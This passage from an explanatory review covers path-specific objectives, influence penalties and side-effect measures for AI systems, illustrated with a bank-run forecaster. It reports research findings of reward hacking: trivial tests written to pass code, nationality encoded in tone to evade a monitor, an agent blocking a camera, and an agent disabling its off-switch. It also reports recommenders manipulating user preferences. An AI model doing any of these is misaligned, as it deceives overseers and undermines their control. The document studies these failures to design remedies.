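| 2 | calm / worried | calm / worried |
| 3 | calm / worried | calm / calm |
| Probability of a run in the cut calculation | 0.433 | 0.300 |

In both towns, depositors panic on a third of mornings if the newspaper withholds its forecast and on two thirds if it prints one. The overall risk of a run is 0.3 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Experiments that also force depositors to panic or prepare would give matching results too. But the cut calculation combines panic under silence with preparation after a forecast. On the mornings when depositors would panic under silence, it has them panic without preparing in Ashford, where the risk is then 0.9, and panic after preparing in Milton, where it is 0.5. On the other mornings they don't panic,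 and the risk is 0.2 in both towns. The best forecast is therefore 0.433 in Ashford and 0.3 in Milton, but the newspaper can't determine which town it is in from any amount of experimental data.

The missing information is how often the same depositors would be worried both with and without a forecast, which nobody can observe. Avin and colleagues prove their result the same way, by constructing two models that predict the same results for every experiment but have different path-specific effects.

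Their example concerns AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both medicines affect survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics only as they would have without AZT. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, which makes it a recanting witness, so this effect is not identifiable. The corresponding effect for painkillers is identifiable, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

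The criterion implies a quick check, which *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains: each arrow leaving X must be able to carry a single value, either the new one or the default. Cutting all influence of the bank forecast passes this check, since the arrow to readers carries "withheld" and the arrow to the score carries q. Cutting the depositors' reaction while keeping the lenders' also passes, provided neither group influences the other. In that case, the newspaper could actually run the experiment by sending the forecast to banks and hiding it from depositors.

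A designer can also avoid the problem by treating all effects that pass through belief the same way. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* shows that the combined effect through a witness is identifiable under standard assumptions, although its division between the witness's paths is not. This may be a small loss for a newspaper that wants forecasts, even though the score would no longer give credit for encouraging sensible preparation. The newspaper can estimate the fully cut score by withholding some forecasts.

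### Why several steps make it harder

A system that acts repeatedly often can't make this choice. In the model Farquhar and colleagues use, an action changes the next S (the robust part of the world), which affects later rewards both directly and through Z (the delicate part). The designer keeps the direct route and cuts the one through Z, so the next S is a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that experiments can't identify their objective for effects beyond a single time step.

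In the earlier example of the cap on withdrawals, the designer cuts the route through nervousness at the second bank but keeps any route through cash moving between the banks. Tuesday's calculation must then treat the cap as in place when working out its effect on cash, but as absent when working out its effect on nervousness. If the first bank imposes a cap exactly when the forecast is 0.5 or more, the designer knows both values. If such a forecast only makes a cap more likely, the designer needs to know how often the bank would have imposed one anyway on the same Monday.

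### What can rescue the estimate

Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulation, extra independence assumptions, and bounds. In a simulator, the designer can run the same morning twice with the same random numbers, once with the forecast and once without, and take panic from one run and preparation from the other. This gives an exact answer if the simulator is the whole environment, as in a video game. If the simulator stands in for a real town, it may be wrong in a way that no data would expose, because one simulator could reproduce Ashford and another Milton, and both would fit every experiment.

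*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) describes how researchers fill the gap by assuming that certain variables are independent of each other across counterfactual worlds, meaning the situations that would follow different interventions. This assumption is enough to identify some path-specific effects, including one that holds the potential witness at its default value throughout. But when the witness must take both values, the effect remains unidentifiable even if every variable has its own independent noise, as *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reports.

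The designer needs a stronger assumption about the witness. If worry with a forecast is independent of worry without one, depositors are worried in both cases with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and the cut risk is 0.344. Independence seems doubtful, since anxious depositors are probably anxious either way. It may be more plausible that a forecast never calms anyone who would otherwise worry, as in Milton. The cut risk is then 0.3.

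Without any such assumption, the designer can still calculate bounds. If j is the probability that depositors are worried in both cases, the cut risk is

0.2 + 0.7(1/3 − j) + 0.3j = 0.433 − 0.4j.

Since j must lie between 0 and 1/3, the cut risk lies between 0.3 and 0.433. A newspaper might find that range narrow enough to be useful. The range may be much wider when the witness has many values or the process has many steps.

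Avin and colleagues note that linear models allow identification even with a recanting witness. If panic added a fixed amount to the risk of a run and preparation subtracted a fixed amount, whether or not the other was present, the average frequency of each would be enough to compute the altered score. The two towns differ only because preparation matters more during a panic.

A designer can also settle for a different objective that an experiment could estimate in principle. For example, holding Z at a fixed value requires only data on what happens when Z is set to that value, though there may be no known way to set a depositor's nervousness. Like a poor baseline, a bad estimate makes the forecast less accurate but doesn't restore the incentive. If the newspaper wrongly used Ashford's figure in Milton, its forecast would be too high, but it would still gain nothing by causing panic.

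### Testing whether forecasts affect outcomes at all

None of this is necessary if readers ignore the forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a way to test whether yes-or-no predictions affect outcomes. The test assigns predictions to cases by coin toss, records the outcomes, and uses a standard statistical test to compare the "yes" cases with the "no" cases. The coin toss is needed because a competent predictor predicts "yes" for banks that are already in trouble, so their outcomes would differ from those of other banks even if nobody read the predictions.

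If α₀ is the probability of the event after a "no" and α₁ its probability after a "yes", they estimate that each group needs at least

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases, where 3.841 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level. If "yes" raises the risk of a run from 0.2 to 0.3, N is about 144. If it raises it only to 0.21, N is about 12,500. These are optimistic figures. The formula finds the size at which an average result just reaches the threshold, so a test of that size detects the effect only about half the time, and a four-in-five chance requires roughly twice as many cases. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for effects too small to detect with the cases available.

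They found no dataset made for studying such effects, so in most of their trials they added artificial effects to ordinary data. For a more realistic test, they used data from a Japanese online clothes shop that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a statistically significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of repeated samples of 100,000 cases. This example tests the statistical method better than it tests whether predictions influence people, because a position on a page is not a forecast.

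A newspaper that already withholds forecasts at random can make a similar comparison without printing false ones. In the bank example, the risk is 0.3 when the newspaper withholds its forecast and 0.41 when it publishes a forecast of 0.3, so the same formula gives about 145 mornings in each group.

Finding no difference is weak evidence that forecasts have no effect. If a forecast raises the risk at weak banks and lowers it equally at strong ones, the averages match. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can't rule out influence in such cases. An effect too small to detect may distort a simple forecast only slightly. With a slope of 0.1, for example, the uncut bank predictor would publish 0.19 instead of the accurate 0.22. But an oracle that answers in free text has far more possible outputs than any random trial could cover. The trial measures how much typical answers influence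 people, while a system that gains from influence would search for the most influential answers.

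## How does cutting a path differ from penalising influence?

If a newspaper's forecasts affect outcomes, a more familiar remedy than cutting a path is an *influence penalty*, which the designer subtracts from the predictor's score and which grows as some variable moves away from a reference value. With a cut, the predictor gains nothing from influence, whereas a penalty lowers its score for it. A penalised predictor therefore still has a reason to manage how its forecasts affect people.

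Both methods need a value for what the outcome would have been without the forecast. A path-specific objective uses that value in the score instead of the actual outcome, whereas a penalty measures the difference between the two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the latter approach in research on side effects, where the no-action baseline is a reference point for measuring impact rather than a standard for judging performance.

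### The bank run with a penalty

Suppose the designer leaves the readers' route open and subtracts λ times the distance between the true probability of a run and 0.3, its value when readers see no forecast. The expected score becomes

0.4q² − 0.3q − 0.2 − λ|r(q) − 0.3|, with r(q) = 0.2 + 0.7q.

The penalty is zero at q = 1/7, where r(q) = 0.3, and rises linearly on either side. On each side, the whole expression therefore curves upward like 0.4q², so its maximum must be at one of three points, q = 1/7 or either end of q's range.

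| Forecast q | True probability of a run | Penalised expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.200 − 0.1λ |
| 1/7 | 0.3 | −0.235 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.100 − 0.6λ |

For λ below 0.2, the predictor still forecasts that a run is certain. Between 0.2 and about 0.347, it switches to a forecast of 0, which lowers the risk of a run from the reference value of 0.3 to 0.2. The lower risk makes the outcome easier to predict, and that benefit outweighs the small penalty. Above 0.347, it publishes a forecast of 1/7, which leaves a run exactly as likely as it would be with no forecast.

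The designer gets the outcome they asked for, but the forecast is less than half the true probability. The predictor outputs 1/7 because that forecast brings the risk to 0.3, and raising λ further never brings the forecast closer to the truth. With a heavy enough penalty, the forecast depends on how strongly readers react to it. If their slope were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the forecast would be 1/9. If the slope were 0.1, a λ of 13 or more would make the predictor forecast a run with probability 1, because any lower forecast would leave the risk below 0.3. The cut predictor outputs 0.3 in all these cases and lets the risk change, which brings it to 0.41 with the original readers.

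The causal diagram shows the same difference. A penalty adds a utility node with an arrow from the outcome, which creates the path forecast → readers → outcome → penalty. By the graphical criterion, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on both the readers' reaction and the outcome. Carey makes this point about penalties in general, arguing that the system will try to control the variable to keep it near its baseline. With λ = 1, for example, the forecast of 1/7 has an expected score of −0.235, which would fall to −0.423 if readers reacted to it as they would to a forecast of 0.3.

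### The person on the path

In the ice-cream example from Farquhar and colleagues, the long way is worth 1, and the short way is worth 10 once the person blocking it is in the river, whether by accident or because the agent "barged" them in. For comparison, they also compute a corrected return that subtracts 11 for barging. They assume the designer doesn't have this figure when building the agent.

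| Agent | What it does | Ordinary return | Return in the cut calculation | Return with the charge of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random slips | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barges by accident. It then deliberately takes the short way, because it starts each calculation from the real present and treats a person already in the river as a fact, however they got there. This can look like profiting from an offence, but taking the long way after an accident would lower the corrected return from −1 to −10 and do nothing for the person in the water.

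Farquhar and colleagues concede that in a setting this simple, the designer could just penalise barging. But the penalty has to be large enough. Barging and then taking the short way earns 10 minus the penalty, while the long way earns 1, so any penalty above 9 prevents barging. If the designer guesses 5, the agent still barges and earns 4 more than it would by going the long way. Cutting the path doesn't require the designer to choose a penalty, which is its main advantage when the variable is somebody's political beliefs.

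The cut also has a drawback that the table only partly shows. If the agent could slip less often by walking more carefully, at a small loss to itself, it would have no reason to do so for the person's sake, because its calculation assumes the person stays on the path whatever happens. An agent facing the charge of 11 would accept some loss to avoid slipping.

### What penalties measure, and against what

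Few designers could write a separate penalty for every possible accident, so most research on penalties looks for a general measure of disturbance. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) divides the problem into choosing a baseline state and choosing a measure of how far the real state deviates from it. *Reachability* penalties measure deviation by which states the agent can still reach. A simple version penalises any loss of the ability to return to the starting point, and a *relative* version penalises the agent when states are harder to reach than they would have been from the baseline.

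*Attainable utility preservation* generalises this from states to goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward of type i, discounted for delay, that the agent could still collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be doing nothing. The agent then maximises

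R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The bank penalty is a small instance of this. Suppose there is one auxiliary reward, worth 1 if the bank survives the day, and the newspaper has nothing further to decide. The attainable reward is 1 − r(q) if the newspaper publishes q and 0.7 if it withholds it, so the difference is |r(q) − 0.3|. The formula differs from the bank penalty only in dividing this difference by 0.7.

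The method is practical because the auxiliary rewards need not mean anything. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid worlds. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since an agent that wedges a crate into a corner or breaks equipment makes many unrelated goals harder to reach. The penalty can also stop the agent from doing its job. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and left nothing attainable, so the scaled penalty was 1 and finishing was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, this value was negative and the agent never finished.

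Turner and colleagues tested the choice of baseline on five problems, and the failures are instructive.

- Against the *starting state*, the agent blocked a pallet that was already on its way to a person. It was resisting a change that it hadn't caused.
- Against *inaction since the start*, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. In the baseline the vase was broken, so an intact vase kept costing it.
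- Against *inaction at each step*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the agent passed all five tests, provided that it could simulate the delayed effects of its actions.

That last version penalised gains in ability as well as losses. An agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch, because avoiding shutdown does not reduce its ability to achieve anything. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes an agent's incentive not to amass power as a bonus of preserving attainable utility.

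*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that people mind side effects because they may want something else done in the same place later. Its agent gets an extra reward for staying able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach some state. A task that would take n steps contributes γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor below 1. On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to interfere. For instance, if a person is eating, the food will soon be unavailable for future tasks, so the agent gains by taking it away.

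The remedy is to compare the real agent with a reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. If the real agent needs n steps, the reference agent would need n′, and nothing is random, the real agent earns the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. With γ = 0.9, an agent that needs 5 steps when the reference needs 3 earns 0.59 instead of 0.73. An agent that needs only 2 still earns 0.73. Saving the food earns nothing, because the reference agent couldn't have reached it. Krakovna and colleagues say there is an *interference incentive* when the default policy doesn't maximise the extra reward for an agent with no task. They prove that their method creates none in deterministic environments. In grid-world tests, the method avoided both interference and side effects, while a reward for reversibility failed whenever the task required something irreversible.

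They disagree with Turner and colleagues about the baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to a shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent shuts the door behind it. Under the step-by-step baseline, the agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to shut the door. A baseline of inaction since the start does give it a reason, but the same baseline led Turner and colleagues' agent to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Undoing an effect is desirable in the first case and defeats the task in the second, and distance from a baseline doesn't distinguish between them.

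*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports later tests in richer settings, where preserving the attainable value of a single random reward function was enough to avoid many side effects with modest overhead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility for cases in which the designer's own reward function may be wrong.

Penalties for one specific harm are simpler, and *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tried one on language-model agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. Among favours the test set up as traps, the share that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help dropped by the same margin. With automatic feedback about what an edit had broken, agents could instead keep granting favours but choose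 safer ways to carry them out. So some of the penalty's safety came from agents doing less, much as the bank predictor avoided influencing readers by telling them less than it knew.

### Penalising shifts in what people want

A recommender system is a harder case, because the variable at risk is the user's preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) name some "safe shifts" that they more or less trust, instead of saying which preferences are good, and treat large departures from those shifts as suspect. One baseline for comparison is the user's initial preferences. Another is how those preferences would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random, a stand-in for having no recommender.

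If the user has preferences u and chooses item x, engagement is their product, uᵀx. The distance from a safe shift is

Σₜ E[uₜᵀxₜ − (uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ)ᵀxₜ],

which is how much less engaging the chosen items would have been to somebody with the safe preferences. In training, Carroll and colleagues add together three versions of engagement, judged by the actual, the initial and the "natural" preferences, with equal weight. Dividing the sum by three shows that this is a penalty in another form: it equals actual engagement minus a third of each distance.

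They tested the method on simulated users who become more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences move to certain regions. The figures below are totals over a user's whole interaction with the system.

| Recommender | Actual engagement | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
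| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users to one region of preference space and showed them items they would have slightly disliked before their preferences changed. The penalty largely prevented this, but reduced actual engagement by about 30%. The improvement in the last two columns was expected because training rewarded exactly those quantities. More encouragingly, the result held when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past clicks, without access to their true preferences. However, the users were simulated using a formula, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would reward manipulation.

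*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a tutorial by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), sums up penalties as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change". It lists Carroll and colleagues' method under both headings, and the formula explains why. Two of its three terms score items using preferences that the recommender can't influence, as a cut would. But the real user picks the items, using preferences that the recommender has influenced, so the recommender can still gain by keeping those preferences close to the reference. Carroll and colleagues themselves warn that minimising only the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that actively keeps people as they are.

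### When to penalise and when to cut

A penalty is better when the harm matters regardless of its cause. Cutting an agent's path through the vase removes its incentive to break the vase, but gives it no incentive to shut the door. Similarly, the bank predictor with its path cut still adds 0.11 to the risk of a run each time the newspaper prints 0.3, and its objective doesn't penalise this. In Farquhar and colleagues' recommender simulation, users' preferences kept drifting after the path was cut, but more slowly.

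Carey gives a case in which the designer may want the system to resist change that others cause. If politically motivated authors are drawing users towards extremism, a recommender with a path-specific objective will let it happen, because the objective only removes the recommender's own incentive to change users, whereas a recommender with a penalty has a reason to suppress the material.

A penalty can also be easier to estimate. The bank penalty compares two probabilities, which the newspaper can estimate from mornings when it prints a forecast and mornings when it doesn't. Carey notes that a penalty on the difference between two such distributions never requires knowing what the same person would have done in both situations. A partial cut often requires that knowledge, as in the recanting witness case.

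The designer can combine the two remedies by cutting the readers' route out of the score and then subtracting the penalty. The expected score is then

−(q − 0.3)² − 0.21 − λ|0.7q − 0.1|,

and the best forecast is 0.3 − 0.35λ until it reaches 1/7. With λ = 0.2, the predictor publishes 0.23 and the true risk is 0.361. It no longer gains by making the outcome predictable, so every step down from 0.3 is a deliberate exchange of accuracy for calm, at a rate the designer has set. This does bring back an incentive to influence readers, but only towards a value that the designer chose.

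That is an advantage only if the chosen value deserves to be a target. A cut also needs a default value, and a bad one misinforms readers, but the predictor does nothing to make it come true. Under a penalty, the predictor has a reason to bring about the reference value. In Hudson's intensive care unit, 90% of one type of patient die if the doctors see no forecast. A penalty for moving the death rate away from 90% would reinforce the predictor's reason to report a 70% risk, which is just low enough to keep the doctors from stepping in. A designer could penalise only extra deaths, but that requires knowing which direction is worse, which is easy with deaths and much harder with opinions.

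Change from outside causes a similar problem. Let λ be 1, and suppose that news about the bank's loans adds 0.1 to the risk before the newspaper prints its forecast. If the reference stays at 0.3, the penalised predictor now publishes 0, because any warning would move the risk further from the reference. The designer can update the reference to 0.4, the risk if the newspaper now printed nothing. The predictor then publishes 1/7, as it did before the news, because only that forecast has the same effect on readers as printing nothing. Under this penalty the newspaper prints 1/7 whether the news is good or bad, so a heavy penalty on all influence through readers makes the forecast uninformative. A cut predictor whose baseline takes the news into account raises its forecast from 0.3 to 0.4.

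### Intended and foreseen effects

Lawyers and moral philosophers distinguish intended harm from merely foreseen harm. Carey gives two formal tests for intended harm, one taken from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. Both compare the policy an agent chose with a worse one it rejected.

- *Additive intent*: the rejected policy would have done at least as well as the chosen one if the variable had been certain to turn out as it does under the chosen policy.
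- *Subtractive intent*: the chosen policy would have done no better than the rejected one if the variable had turned out as it would under the rejected policy.

(Strictly, the variable must belong to a smallest set for which this holds.) The uncut bank predictor passes both tests. It publishes 1, which has an expected score of −0.10, rather than 0.9, which has an expected score of −0.146. If readers' fear were fixed at the level a forecast of 1 causes, 0.9 would be the better choice, scoring −0.09. If their fear were fixed at the level a forecast of 0.9 causes, 0.9 would again be better, because 1 would score −0.17. The predictor therefore exaggerates because of the fear that exaggerating causes.

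The penalised predictor also passes, though less obviously. With λ = 1, it publishes 1/7, which scores −0.235, rather than 0.3, which would score −0.364. If readers were certain to stay as calm as 1/7 makes them, publishing 0.3 would score better, at −0.21. If they were as worried as 0.3 makes them, publishing 1/7 would score −0.423. The predictor therefore understates the risk in order to keep its readers calm, and this is intentional even though the cause is good. The cut predictor fails both tests because its score doesn't depend on how the real readers react.

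Carey defines an *impact incentive* for effects that an agent produces without intending them. An agent has one when every optimal policy can leave a variable more than some set distance from its value under a baseline policy. The decision must affect both the variable and the utility, but possibly along separate paths. The cut predictor has an impact incentive on the real outcome. Whenever the noise falls between 0.3 and 0.41, printing the best forecast causes a run that wouldn't have happened if nothing had been printed. The predictor doesn't intend that run, but the designer can foresee it and is still responsible for deciding to print the forecast.

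The line between the two kinds of effect also depends on how somebody draws the diagram. Carey considers a learner that estimates the long-run reward of each action and picks the one with the highest estimate. If the diagram treats the whole learner as one agent pursuing reward, the agent has a control incentive on the future state of the world. If it treats only the last step as the agent, with the goal of picking the highest estimate, the future state becomes a side effect, although nothing physical has changed. A bank predictor that tries out forecasts, records their average scores and prints the best one fits both descriptions. It prints 1 and frightens depositors under either description, so to find out whether it intends to frighten them, a designer has to include the process that produced the averages in the diagram.

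## Which training methods cut influence paths, and how have they performed?

In 2020, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built a simulated recommender to show that selection between models can favour those that change their users. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test whether a path-specific objective would remove that advantage. This is the most direct test of the idea, though the system recommends articles instead of making forecasts.

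### A recommender with one path cut

The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. A table represents the users' preferences as the probability that each type of user clicks on each type of article. At each step, ten users arrive, mostly from the more loyal types, and the recommender picks an article type for each of them. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Users who click become more loyal, and users grow more interested in whatever they see, whether or not they click. Twenty of these environments run in parallel for 2,000 steps.

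The recommenders are small neural networks trained in two ways. Gradient descent teaches each one to predict its users' clicks, and every ten steps population-based training replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best. Only the copying rewards changing users, so Farquhar and colleagues cut the influence path there. The recommenders still learned from real clicks, but the scores used to choose which ones to keep were based on preferences they had not influenced.

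Suppose, with invented numbers, that one recommender shows a group of users only sport until their chance of clicking on it rises from 0.3 to 0.5, while another shows them a mixture and leaves the chance at 0.3. If the score uses real clicks, the first recommender scores higher and the procedure copies it. If the score uses the users' original preferences, a sports article scores 0.3 for both recommenders, so changing the users' preferences does not raise the score.

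The experiment tried all three kinds of baseline:

- The fixed value was the table of preferences recorded at the start.
- The policy baseline simulated how preferences would have developed under a recommender that picks articles at random.
- The state baseline was a rule that each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy hardly changed. Loyalties drifted as fast as before, as intended, because Farquhar and colleagues had left that path open. Each version added less than 15% to the training time. Farquhar and colleagues plot the drift but don't give a figure for how much of it the cut prevented.

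The close match between the baselines may not carry over to predictors. Population-based training only ranks the recommenders, so a baseline that is wrong in the same way for all of them can still put them in the right order. Each recommender also keeps learning its users' real tastes through gradient descent. A bank forecaster has no second source of information like this, so if its baseline overstates the silent readers' reaction by 0.1, its published forecast is too high by 0.1.

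Preferences also drifted when a recommender picked articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows the same topics more often, so it causes faster drift even if it isn't rewarded for causing drift. The amount of drift is therefore an imperfect measure of a recommender's incentive to cause it.

This complicates the comparison with Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's own remedy, *context swapping*, which moves every recommender to a different environment at each step. A recommender that has made its users more predictable then loses them to another recommender and receives users that another recommender has shaped. The method is attractive because it needs no causal model or simulated counterfactual. It uses real users in another environment in place of the users the recommender would have had if it had done nothing.

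Farquhar and colleagues describe context swapping as a restricted policy baseline with two defects. First, the recommenders eventually return to environments they have already visited, so the method weakens the incentive to influence users but doesn't remove it. In a strict rotation through 20 environments, for example, each recommender would return to the same environment after 20 steps. Second, the environments diverge over time. A proper policy baseline starts each calculation from the users' present state, whereas users in another environment may have had a different history.

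In the experiment, context swapping seemed to work well at first, because constantly switching users slowed learning and an inaccurate recommender causes little drift. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate than they would have been without swapping, and preferences drifted further. A comparison between recommenders of equal accuracy would have been easier to interpret.

Context swapping would not help with the bank forecaster. Its forecast influences depositors and is scored against the outcome on the same day, so moving the forecaster to another bank the next morning would be too late.

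### Methods that protect the reward

Several earlier proposals also cut influence paths, though most protect the system's reward instead of people's preferences. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two ways an agent could corrupt its reward. The agent could change the reward function, which is the program that turns information about the world into a number, or the feedback that trains this program. Or it could corrupt the information that goes into the program. A bank forecaster that rewrote its scoring software would be doing the first, and one that influenced the editor who records bank runs would be doing the second.

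The first kind is possible in some versions of Super Mario, which contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

*Current-reward-function optimisation* removes the benefit an agent would get from changing its reward function. The agent uses its current reward function to judge every future state, even those in which it has a different one. Suppose an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each diamond could rewrite its program to give 1,000 for standing still. Its current reward function gives nothing for standing still, so the rewrite would only leave it with fewer diamonds. The idea is older than path-specific objectives, with versions dating from 2007. Farquhar and colleagues classify it as a cut in which a fixed value replaces the reward function.

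*Counterfactual rewards* instead use the reward function that would have resulted from a default policy, as the policy-baseline agent did in the grid world with rocks and diamonds. In 2020, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues made the related proposal that an agent's actions must not influence how it learns its reward function. One way to do this is to base the reward function on what would have happened if the agent had not acted.

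Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed *decoupled approval* in the same year. The agent takes one action and receives a reward for a different one, so an action that corrupts the person or program giving the reward gains nothing. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, the variable to protect is the mechanism that generates the reward, and the baseline is a second action sampled independently from the agent's policy.

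To apply this kind of baseline to the bank run, suppose that the forecaster draws two forecasts, prints one, and compares the other with what happens. If training credits the score only to the unprinted forecast, the best unprinted forecast is the risk that the printed one produces, so the policy stops changing only at 2/3, the self-consistent forecast. This is Taylor and Olah's rule in another form. The standard convergence results don't cover it, because they require a baseline that doesn't depend on the policy in training. If training credited the printed forecast too, the forecaster would again head for 0 or 1.

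| Method | Variable to protect | What replaces its real value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | Users' preferences | A model of the user, learned once | No credit for changing opinions |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | Reward function | Its present value | No credit for altering it |
| Counterfactual rewards | Reward function | Its value under a default policy | No credit for altering it or for steering the user's corrections |
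| Uninfluenceable reward learning | The process that learns the reward function | Its course if the agent had not acted | No credit for steering what it learns |
| Decoupled approval | Mechanism that generates the reward | Its value under a separate draw from the same policy | An action earns nothing by corrupting its own reward |
| Context swapping | Users' preferences | Users from another environment | Less credit for changing users, with more drift in the long run |

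*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the protected variable can't directly influence the rest of the world. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a general method has to drop this assumption. The assumption is reasonable for a scoring program, which affects little besides the score, but it fails for the bank's depositors, whose reaction matters to the forecaster only because it influences whether there is a run.

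### Withholding credit for later steps

One search of preprints posted since 2025 found no direct test of a path-specific objective on a language model. The closest work is *MONA*, also led by Farquhar, which tested a broader restriction on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later. The overseer makes that judgment without seeing what actually happens.

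In the first experiment, the model received a programming task in plain English, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how well they covered the task. The code's score depended on how many tests it passed. The model could therefore cheat by writing correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer.

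Both training methods used these scores. The only difference was that ordinary training also let the code's score influence how the model wrote tests. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training led to easy tests, high measured scores, and code that did badly on separate, more thorough tests. MONA led to lower measured scores and better code.

An unusual feature of the set-up limits how far this result generalises. The model could already solve such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" so that training could still improve its performance. They believe this affected how it explored and learned.

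In the second experiment, on concealment, the model rewrote a synthetic loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

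With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with suspicion, then used that difference in its decision. The monitor detected almost none of this, giving penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, which shows that nationality was driving its decisions. The MONA model's performance did not change, and it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

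The monitor may have contributed little to the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the model received more reward for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention nationality openly and still encoded it in the tone. The researchers suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The third experiment used a small grid world, where the agent could plan over more steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole, and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can push both in, which increases its total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this. The MONA agent, which optimised one step at a time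 with a good approval function, pushed in only one box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed to plan further ahead to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough for the agent to finish the task but too short for it to learn to block the camera.

Like a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't credit an action for what it achieves through certain later variables, but it removes more. A path-specific objective removes only the routes through delicate variables, so the agent can still plan through everything else. MONA removes all later rewards, so the designer needn't decide which variables are delicate or estimate how they would have developed under a default. For example, the forecaster described earlier could raise its score on Tuesday by making a second bank's depositors nervous on Monday. Training Monday's forecast on Monday's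 score alone would remove that incentive, and the designer wouldn't need to know how nervous the depositors would otherwise have been. The drawback is that any useful foresight has to come from the overseer.

The resemblance does not hold within a single step. MONA does not prevent a forecast from influencing its outcome on the same day, or code from simply checking for the expected test inputs and printing the answers. *MONA* describes this as a trade-off that turns a problem that may take many steps to unfold into one that an overseer can inspect at a single step. This helps only if each step is small enough for the overseer to judge.

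The overseer's approval must also be independent of real consequences, for the same reason that a baseline can't depend on the current output. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the actual result of passing each summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker. The model could no longer coordinate with its future self in training, but it learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, so nationality again affected the decisions.

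Even when MONA works, it can reduce performance, because an overseer won't approve a good plan that looks bad. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered monitoring and fixing the reward sufficient for those systems. They also note that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so a model could still pursue a scheme over many steps for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training.

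### A forecast for each possible reaction

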